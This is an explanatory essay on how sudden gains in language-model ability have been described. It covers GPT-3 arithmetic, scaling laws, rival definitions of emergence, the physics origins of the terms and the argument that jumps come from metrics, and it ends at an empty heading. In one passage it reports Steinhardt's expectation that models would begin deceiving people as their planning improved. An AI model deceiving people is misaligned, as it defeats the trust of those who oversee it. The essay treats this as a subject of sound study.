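# "Breakthroughs" and "phase transitions": how sudden gains in AI ability have been described

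## What do researchers mean by a breakthrough, an emergent ability or a phase transition?

AI researchers use the terms "breakthrough", "emergent ability" and "phase transition" for gains in ability that seem to come suddenly, usually as developers build larger language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write and follow instructions. The terms spread through the research literature in 2022, and two influential papers from that year use the same example, adding two three-digit numbers.

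The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which OpenAI described eight models called GPT-3. The models differed chiefly in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion. Each model was given the same 2,000 additions, along with 50 solved ones as examples. The smallest got three right. A model with 6.7 billion parameters got 18, which is still under 1 per cent. At 13 billion parameters the score was 8.4 per cent, and at 175 billion it was 80.4 per cent. OpenAI had given none of the models special training in arithmetic, and its researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like an error in calculation than a failure of memory.

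A fixed set of test problems like this is a benchmark, and the rule that turns a model's answers into a score is a metric. OpenAI's metric counted only exactly correct sums, so an answer with one wrong digit scored no better than nonsense. "Scale" means the size of the training effort, measured in parameters, the amount of training text or training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, placed the start of GPT-3's rise in three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, or 2.3 × 10²² operations. Either measure can go on the horizontal axis with little difference, since developers have mostly increased the two together.

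### Smooth error and abrupt scores

The arithmetic scores would have attracted less notice if everything about the models had improved in the same lurching way. Their loss did not. Loss is the average prediction error that training reduces: it is high when a model gave a low probability to the text that in fact came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or computation grow. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula of this kind is a scaling law, and its basic form is

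L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the chosen measure of scale, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant and α fixes how fast the loss comes down. The exponent is usually small. If it is 0.05, ten times more computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what remains. The slope differs between experimental settings, which is why the law counts only as a local empirical model, and not as a universal theorem, in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

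Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, observed that developers could forecast a model's loss on a broad mix of text but not its score on a particular task. They argued that both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, and that part can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. Similarly, daily weather varies far more than a seasonal average. Their argument does not explain why performance on addition rose suddenly at the point it did, and Ganguli and colleagues conceded that when and why such leaps happen is unclear.

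Their other examples are less dramatic. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing would earn 25 per cent. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent. With Google's program-writing models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters. A score that doubles when the model doubles in size is a much weaker case than one that goes from 8 to 80, but both have been called "abrupt". Critics also dispute how much of any such leap comes from the metric.

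### Four kinds of sudden gain

The jump in three-digit addition scores is between models of different sizes. The eight GPT-3 models were trained separately, and the curve joins their final scores, so it does not show a single model improving from 8 to 80 per cent. Researchers also use the same terms for other kinds of events.

A single model can improve suddenly during training, even though its size stays fixed. OpenAI researchers reported a case of this in 2022 and called it grokking. A network memorised its training examples but still performed at chance level on new ones. Much later, as training continued, it began to solve the new ones almost perfectly. Ganguli and colleagues distinguished grokking from their own subject in a footnote. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, connects the two and reads grokking as a phase transition from memorising to understanding.

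Most users notice jumps between successive products, such as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or the arrival of ChatGPT. A new product usually differs from the last in its data, later training and interface as well as its scale. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, attribute ChatGPT's overnight popularity mainly to a simple interface on top of models that developers could already use. Such jumps are easily confused with the effects of scale. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, likens the effect of ChatGPT's release to a "phase transition" of the whole field and credits Wei and colleagues with making that view rigorous. Their paper could not have measured the effect of ChatGPT's release, because it came out in June 2022, months before ChatGPT, and compares the test scores of models of different sizes.

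Some researchers also call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that apply the term to numerical understanding, analogical reasoning or legal reasoning for this reason alone. This use of the term describes where an ability comes from, so it can apply even to an ability that grew slowly.

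Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A steep curve across the GPT-3 family does not imply that a model will improve suddenly halfway through its training, and grokking in a small network on an artificial task does not imply that next year's product will surprise people. Researchers have to test for connections by experiment, and sometimes they find one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On four tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose abruptly, and the loss was often a good guide to the score regardless of model size. For those four tests, at least, jumps between model sizes and jumps during training appear to be the same phenomenon, though the experiment has no bearing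 on products.

### Competing definitions of "emergent"

Researchers have tried harder to define "emergent" than the other terms, but they have not agreed on a meaning. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses in the literature. Some researchers call a property emergent when a model shows it without explicit training for it. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property that the model learned from its pre-training data, the large body of text used in its initial training. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A narrower version of their definition emphasizes that the change is sharp and that nobody could have predicted the model size at which it occurs.

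An ability can meet one of these definitions but not another. Besides testing arithmetic, OpenAI's researchers gave the GPT-3 models words with rotated letters, such as "lyinevitab", and asked for the original, "inevitably". The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Parameters | Three-digit addition | Restoring a rotated word |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 4.63 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 9.27 |
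| 760 million | 0.30 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Nobody trained the models for either task, and the researchers thought the word puzzles too artificial to be likely in the training text, though they could not confirm this. Solving the puzzles therefore counts as emergent in the sense of "not explicitly trained for". It does not count in the sense of being absent in smaller models, because even the smallest solved nearly 5 per cent, or in the sense of appearing sharply, because the score rises at every size. Addition is emergent in all three senses. The choice of puzzle also matters. Wei and colleagues list unscrambling words among their emergent abilities, but they used a different test, with two worked examples in the prompt where OpenAI had used a hundred.

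Rogers and Luccioni object to every definition on their list. If "emergent" means learned from the data, it describes any successful training, and "learned" would do. The definition by size is open to challenge whenever someone gets the same behaviour from a smaller model, and Wei and colleagues themselves allow that better data may produce an ability at a smaller scale. Sharpness is hard to establish from so few models. Because OpenAI trained nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the table cannot show whether performance on addition jumped or rose steadily between those sizes.

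"Not explicitly trained for" can mean that the training text contained nothing relevant, or only that the developers did not know what it contained. Rogers and Luccioni remark that in the second case, training a language model becomes a very expensive way of finding out what is on the web. Their example is ChatGPT's plausible-looking (and often illegal) chess moves, which are no surprise when so many game records are online. They knew of no proven case of the first kind, because nobody had a method for tracing an output to everything in the data that might have helped produce it. A search for exact matches, like OpenAI's for its addition problems, is not enough because a near-match can help too. This lack of proof does not show that the models were copying, and the failures to carry a one suggest that they were not, at least in arithmetic.

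Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that the debate over emergent abilities has moved away from what "emergent" means in the study of complex systems. There, a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can predict a system's behaviour without reference to its smallest parts. They give the example of fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. An emergent property in this sense need not appear suddenly. To call a model's arithmetic emergent, a researcher would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that accounts for the sums, which a graph of test scores cannot reveal, whatever its shape. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and note that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

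Havlík regards sharpness, unpredictability and the absence of explicit training as features that accompany a single underlying process, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as rival definitions. He may be right, but rotated words show only one of these features. Until someone identifies the process, writers who use "emergent" still need to say which feature they mean.

### Interchangeable terms and the two senses of "breakthrough"

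Researchers have examined the other terms less closely. Havlík lists the labels they have given to abrupt improvement: "discontinuous dynamics", "phase transitions", "breakthroughs", "emergence", "breaks", "phase change" and "phase transitions in semantic space". He observes that recent papers often use them interchangeably, but his sources do not all describe the same kind of event. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, whereas Olsson and colleagues, from whom he takes "phase change", described a change early in the training of a single model. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system as a condition such as temperature passes a critical value, as when water freezes. Wei and colleagues borrowed the term for a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems, and many AI papers use it for any sharp change.

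In its technical sense, a "breakthrough" is a pattern in which a score stays near zero or chance over many model sizes and then rises steeply. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, introduced a measure of this called breakthroughness, along with one called linearity for scores that respond steadily to scale. Researchers commonly calculate breakthroughness by dividing the total rise in the score by the median step between neighbouring models. This gives about 320 for the addition scores in the table and about 7 for the rotated words. The result depends on the particular series of models as well as the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments with many networks that differed only in their random seed. From the results, one series with a breakthrough and another that improved smoothly could be picked out.

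Most readers will take "breakthrough" to mean an important achievement, and researchers use it that way too. When Google's researchers presented PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, they wrote of "breakthrough few-shot performance", meaning that it did very well on many tasks. Havlík quotes the phrase, and about a page later he uses "breakthroughs" as one of his terms for sudden rises on a graph.

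Sudden gains and important advances do not always coincide. Accuracy on three-digit addition rises very sharply as models get larger, but a pocket calculator does it better. When translating into English, the largest GPT-3 model scored 5 points higher on a standard scale than earlier systems that had learned without matched pairs of texts, although OpenAI had not designed its training for translation. Yet beyond the smallest model, scores for Romanian-to-English translation rose gradually, with no step up in size adding much more than five points.

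## How did these words enter research on language models?

Wei and colleagues took most of their vocabulary from older work. They traced "emergence" to a physicist's 1972 essay, by way of a recent blog post. For "phase transition", they cited a 1987 paper on networks in AI. The earlier writers made different claims and attached conditions that were mostly dropped as the terms were passed on.

### Levels of organisation in physics

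In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that particle physicists are not the only scientists who do fundamental work. Anderson, who studied solids at Bell Laboratories, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that scientists could reconstruct everything else from those laws. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy, in which chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, molecular biology obeys the laws of chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences. He argued that each level needs its own laws and concepts, so psychology is not just applied biology.

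His first example was a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics do not favour either orientation of the pyramid, and the nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen the heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, and for a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms the possibility can be ignored. Ammonia and sugar differ in kind, since only sugar has a lasting orientation, but the rate of inversion falls gradually along the series until it is negligible.

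Anderson wrote only briefly about abrupt change. He explained that, in the limit of infinitely many particles, matter undergoes "mathematically sharp" phase transitions into less symmetrical states, such as crystals and superconductors. He was describing what a very large body can do, and did not suggest that a small one would suddenly transform as it gained particles. He was more interested in how hard such behaviour is to derive. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

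The word "emergence" does not occur in Anderson's essay. Krakauer and colleagues use its title to summarize what the word means in the study of complex systems, where it concerns levels of description. AI researchers took up a different idea from the essay, that differences in quantity become differences in quality, which Anderson credited to Marx in his closing lines. Anderson was also wary of extending his physics very far. He wrote that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple physical systems and the way it appears in living or cultural ones.

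### Neural networks and critical points

Another physicist, Hopfield, brought "emergent" to neural networks in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He asked whether some of the brain's ability to compute might come simply from having many interacting neurons, much as a magnet's stable orientation comes from many interacting atoms. In his model, each neuron is either on or off. At random moments, a neuron adds up the input from its neighbours, weighted by connection strength, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold or off if it doesn't. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield strengthened the connection between two neurons for every pattern in which they matched and weakened it for every pattern in which they differed.

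He then defined a quantity resembling the energy of a magnet,

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, and V is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. If connections are equally strong in both directions, E never rises when a neuron switches, so the network runs downhill into a stable state. That state is usually the stored pattern closest to the starting point. A memory of this kind could take the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" and return the full reference to a physics article. No single neuron holds the memory, and the network still works if a few of them fail.

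For Hopfield, an emergent property belongs to a collection and arises from the interaction of its simple parts. It does not have to appear at any particular size. His network of N neurons could store about 0.15N patterns before recall became poor, so a network twice as large could store twice as many. With 100 neurons, it recalled almost all of 5 stored patterns exactly. When he stored 15, about half came back with fewer than five errors and the rest turned into something quite different. The most drastic change he reported was a failure, in which overloading the network with new patterns made all the old ones irretrievable too.

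Abrupt change was the main subject of Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987) they predicted that a large network would suddenly behave differently when quantities such as its number of links passed a critical value. Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, tested the prediction on a method that psychologists and AI researchers used to model memory. Each node in the network stands for an item. A source node receives a constant input, and its activity spreads along the links to related items according to the rule

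A(t) = C + (1 − γ) A(t − 1) + α R A(t − 1)

Here A lists each node's activity at step t, C is the outside input, γ is the share of activity lost at each step, α sets how much activity passes to neighbours, and R holds the link strengths. The theory gives two critical values. The first is an average of one link per node. Below it, activity stays close to the source, and above it, activity can reach distant parts of the network. The second is α = γ. Total activity settles at a steady level when α is smaller than γ and keeps growing when α is larger.

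The three researchers generated random networks of 100 nodes and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. An average of one link per node corresponds to 50 links, because each link joins two nodes. The share of active nodes rose fairly smoothly through that point, as they had expected of such a small network. But relative to their average, the results varied most from trial to trial at about 50 links, and large fluctuations are a typical sign of a phase transition. In further experiments, total activity rose sharply when α reached γ, as predicted. Shrager and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect abrupt transitions where they had generally assumed smooth ones, and that these effects are hard to notice in small systems.

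That last remark is close to what AI researchers would write about language models 35 years later. However, Shrager and colleagues varied the number of links and the flow of activity in their networks, never the size. Size mattered only because a larger network would have shown a sharper transition. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) showed that phase transitions must exist in infinite versions of certain models of the brain's cortex, but said that finite versions may have no transitions in the classical sense, only marked changes in their temporary behaviour.

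Others already doubted that such ideas would help anyone build an intelligent machine. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), Danny Hillis, who designed a computer with 65,536 processors, discussed the hope that a big enough network would reach a "critical mass" and begin to think. He compared this with how the forces between water molecules make water turn suddenly to steam. He found the idea seductive because it promised intelligence without the trouble of understanding it. But he objected that the concept of emergence does not tell a builder how to make such a system or why it would work.

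Researchers applied the physics idea of a phase transition most exactly in work on hard search problems. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) examined problems such as finding a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every node of a network once. Random networks with few links almost never contain one, while those with many links almost always do. According to theory, the change comes at an average of ln N + ln ln N links per node in a network of N nodes, or about 6.1 links for 100 nodes. Their experimental results matched this prediction, and the change became sharper as the networks grew.

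The computer also had to search longest at this same point. With fewer links, the program quickly ran out of routes to try, and with more, it quickly found one that worked. Near the critical value, many routes almost worked, and the program spent a long time trying them. Cheeseman and colleagues cited Huberman and Hogg and, like them, could say in advance which quantity mattered and roughly where its critical value lay. They called that quantity an "order parameter", a term physicists normally reserve for a measurement that distinguishes one phase from another, such as the magnetisation of a magnet.

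### An argument about risk

These ideas entered research on language models as part of a warning. In 2021 a Stanford group led by Rishi Bommasani published a long report on "foundation models", large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The group called behaviour emergent when training induces it implicitly and nobody builds it on purpose. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt replied that October in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He thought the group's definition better described a self-organising system. He took emergence to mean that varying some quantity produces a qualitative change in behaviour, and he glossed this with Anderson's title. The quantity did not have to be size, since one of his examples was ice melting as the temperature rises.

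Steinhardt called phase transitions the "companion" of emergence, because emergent behaviour often, though not always, appears quickly at some threshold. He noted that GPT-3's arithmetic appeared with only a thirtyfold increase in model size. He worried about how much time people would have to react. He estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a technology. A skill such as hacking might therefore arrive before anyone had prepared for its misuse. He also expected models to start deceiving people as they became better at planning, and wanted researchers to start thinking a decade ahead.

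In January 2022, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) gave a fuller version of the argument, beginning with Anderson and then drawing examples from many fields. A little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough produces a nuclear reaction. DNA can encode a genome, which small molecules cannot do. An individual water molecule is not wet. In a small population nearly everyone has to farm or hunt, but a larger one can support specialists.

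Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transitions" for "cases where the change is sharp". Uranium's abrupt change fits both terms, but specialisation increases gradually as a population grows, so it is emergent but not a phase transition.

He soon dropped the distinction. His main evidence from AI was four episodes. Cheap storage had made it practical for computers to learn from data, and faster hardware had made deep neural networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned tasks from a few examples in their prompts, and in grokking, a network had improved suddenly late in training. Later in the same essay he called all four phase transitions, dated them to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often.

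That inference is weak. The price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to around $9,000 in 1990, and learning from data became the dominant approach over the 1980s and 1990s, so both changes were fairly gradual. Steinhardt conceded in a footnote that he had probably favoured recent events in choosing his list. That bias would make the gaps between events seem to shrink even if they had not. The more modest part of his argument still holds. Many researchers predict the future of AI by extending current trends, and even a gradual change can make those predictions wrong if it leads to behaviour that nobody was measuring.

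### Safe investments and surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about this worry for policymakers and funders as well as researchers. They used the contrast between smooth changes in loss and abrupt changes in scores to explain why companies would keep building models whose effects they could not foresee. A scaling law lets a developer calculate what a larger model will cost and how far its loss will fall. Since lower loss usually brings better performance on average, the calculation makes a large investment less risky. But the developer cannot use it to predict which abilities the model will have, or whether some of them will be harmful. Safety tests on a small model may not help much either, if a harmful ability appears only in larger models.

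"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" called sudden gains "abrupt specific capability scaling", a clumsy but fairly clear term. It treated them separately from another source of surprise, which is that people may not know what a finished model can do until somebody types the right request. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players discovered that the model could already discuss any topic. Wei and colleagues later gave both reasons for calling emergent abilities unpredictable.

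"Beyond the Imitation Game", the June 2022 paper that introduced BIG-bench, used the terms "breakthrough" and "linear", which are not borrowed from physics. They describe the shape of the curve of a task's score against model size, without implying a cause. The paper also reported that a task's loss could improve steadily with size among small models whose scores had not yet begun to rise.

### The 2022 definition and its evidence

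The paper by Wei and colleagues appeared in the same month. Its sixteen authors came from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina. Although they included Bommasani, whose definition Steinhardt had criticised, they adapted Steinhardt's definition, which they traced to Anderson's essay: emergence is when quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. For language models, they narrowed this to the definition by size, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In practice, they counted an ability as absent when a model scored near chance and present when it scored well above.

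Wei and colleagues did not train new models for the purpose. They surveyed published results and listed the smallest scale at which each ability had appeared. These are four of their entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
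| MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues' most memorable example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design as GPT-3, and its 540-billion-parameter version did better than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model may succeed at a task that the largest current models fail, and they called such tasks "prime candidates" for future emergence. The result shows that OpenAI's researchers gave up on scale too early. It is weaker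 evidence that the gain was sudden, because Google trained no version of PaLM between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

The list also includes chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it was useless or harmful in small models and helpful in large ones. With LaMDA, a family of Google models, chain-of-thought prompting did better than ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters by one description, or 68 billion according to the list. This is an advantage over another method, which differs from a new ability in the everyday sense.

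They also said that the model sizes in their list were not fixed properties of the tasks. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to make progress on sums of four and five digits, but when another team trained LaMDA models to write out their working, this began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not. Better training data may have been the reason, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to find out.

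Wei and colleagues warned in the paper that if only an exactly correct answer earns credit, small improvements that build up over a long answer can be mistaken for emergence. They checked six BIG-bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models with scores close to chance. They still thought the metric was at best part of the explanation, because multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context also showed jumps, and the improving loss did not show the model size at which a score would rise sharply. Later critics made the argument about metrics much more forcefully.

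### How the terms merged

Wei and colleagues used the term "phase transition" in one sentence of the paper. After describing curves that stay near chance up to a critical scale and then climb, they wrote that this kind of qualitative change "is also known as a *phase transition*" and cited Huberman and Hogg's 1987 work. They kept the idea that small systems may give no warning of how large ones behave. Huberman and Hogg had also identified the critical quantity and used theory to predict its value before the experiment. Wei and colleagues had no such theory and did not claim to have one. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do.

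That sentence dropped Steinhardt's distinction. He had wanted a word for gradual changes that end in something qualitatively new, and Wei and colleagues discussed a good example. GPT-3 and PaLM had set records on several tests where specially trained models used to do best, and partly as a result, researchers were turning from specialised models to general-purpose ones. Steinhardt could have called the abilities behind this shift emergent, however the scores had risen. Wei and colleagues said that the abilities were "not necessarily emergent", because the scores had risen smoothly and predictably, but they did call the shift among researchers emergent.

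"Breakthrough" soon joined the other two. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (December 2022) compares 12 BIG-bench tasks that improve steadily with 6 that show breakthroughs. A footnote describes the breakthrough pattern as similar to emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. The paper changes the horizontal axis again, plotting scores against the models' perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error that would equal 8 for a model choosing blindly among eight equally likely continuations. Scores on the six breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below about 8.

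## Are the jumps in the models or in the way they are scored?

A graph of test scores against model size depends on the models, the rule for scoring their answers, and which sizes researchers trained. Researchers who doubt that abilities appear suddenly have mostly looked for the cause of the apparent jumps in the scoring. Their case is easier to weigh with a numerical measure of how sudden a rise is.

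### Breakthroughness and linearity

Breakthroughness and linearity, the two measures from BIG-bench, are numbers of this kind. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard restate the formulas in an appendix to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Put the models in order of size, call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest. (I takes a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest one does.) Then

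breakthroughness = I / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

linearity = I / √mean((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Both formulas divide the whole rise by a typical step between neighbouring models. Breakthroughness uses a median, which a single large step hardly affects, so it is high when one step accounts for most of the rise. Linearity is low in that case because it uses a mean of squares, which the large step dominates.

Suppose five models score 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. The total rise is 0.59, in steps of 0.02, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.56. Dividing the total rise by the root median square of the steps, 0.02, gives a breakthroughness of 29.5. Dividing it by their root mean square, about 0.28, gives a linearity of about 2.1. If the scores were 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, every step would be 0.15 and both measures would be 4.

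These numbers depend heavily on which models are in the series. When scores rise evenly, both equal the number of steps, so five models get 4 and nine get 8. Filling in a gap can make a breakthrough disappear. If three more models between the last two in the first example scored 0.18, 0.32 and 0.46, breakthroughness would drop from 29.5 to 4.2. Leaving out small models can do the same. All eight GPT-3 models give about 320 for three-digit addition, but the four largest give about 11. If several small models score exactly zero, the median step can also be zero, which leaves breakthroughness undefined.

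### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put the blame mainly on the metric. They start from the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. For the sake of illustration, they assume that the average loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

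loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The probability p that the model gets a given token right is e^(−loss), so p also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the right answer has L tokens and that the metric gives credit only when all of them are correct. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of full credit is p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

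| Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the model's mistakes fall from five to two, but its score barely rises. A further fall to 0.5 mistakes takes the score to 0.60. The model improves steadily throughout, but a graph of the right-hand column appears to show a sudden jump.

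A short test makes the effect worse. A model whose true score is 0.001 will usually get all of 100 questions wrong, so the graph will show zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention the shortage of large models, which leaves wide gaps at the end of the curve, where the score climbs fastest.

The researchers acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. A forgotten carry, for example, spoils the next digit. But the formula is good enough for a rough check on the GPT-3 scores. The cube root of each score gives the chance of getting one digit right in a three-digit sum. That chance is about 0.11 for the smallest model, little better than picking digits at random, then 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. The breakthroughness of these figures is about 25, compared with 320 for the original scores, so most of the measured suddenness was due to the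 metric.

The scoring does not explain all of the jump. Converting the same figures back into loss implies that the error per digit fell by about 5 per cent with each doubling of model size up to 6.7 billion parameters, and by nearly half with each doubling after that. A single power law cannot produce this change in rate. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a rival explanation by Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has breaks. They allow that some abilities may appear abruptly for that reason, while others only seem to.

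### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside programmers, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When scored on exact answers, they showed the familiar jump on problems whose answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as expected from p^L.

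Berti and colleagues find these curves less smooth than Schaeffer and colleagues say, and they doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. A model that answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object to a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent. These are good reasons not to call the smaller models competent, but the models' answers were still getting closer to the right string of digits before the score for exact answers rose, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues needed to show.

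Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that if sudden gains were a property of the models, the gains should appear under any sensible metric. They applied the breakthroughness formula, which they call an emergence score, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the cases came from two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model puts its highest probability on the right option.

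That percentage would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for most of the cases anyway. The cutoff also matters. According to Berti and colleagues, a case had to score over 100 to count, and they would consider anything above 20. Their example of an obvious jump, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, gets only 8.5 because the early gains of 5 and 10 points keep the result low. Four models scoring 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 80 per cent would get about 160, although their last step is not much bigger.

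Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million), and some will show a jump by chance.

For their last test, the researchers tried to create jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they invented a metric that counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, and the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks, trained to classify handwritten characters and digits, improved gradually on single images but appeared to leap when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set right.

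The image experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump. Finding out whether that happened with a particular language model requires rescoring its answers.

### When only the whole answer counts

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are mirages. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jump height increases gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Like token edit distance, jump height is a smooth metric for the same progress.

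Barak argues that the world is full of hurdles. Reasoning often requires many steps in a row, and one bad step can send everything after it off course. If each step of a 100-step task has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 37 per cent if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and to 90 per cent if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. These figures come from the same p^L formula, but here the strict metric is appropriate because a single false step invalidates a proof.

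Knowing the formula doesn't necessarily help a forecaster either. People may not know how to break a hard task into steps until somebody has solved it, so the forecaster may have no smoother quantity to track. Barak concludes that a developer could predict a planned model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation cannot.

Barak and others had earlier trained networks to work out whether certain bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The error dropped suddenly, and so did the loss, which usually changes more smoothly. The connections to the relevant bits had been strengthening all along, but neither metric showed this progress.

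### Multiple-choice tests

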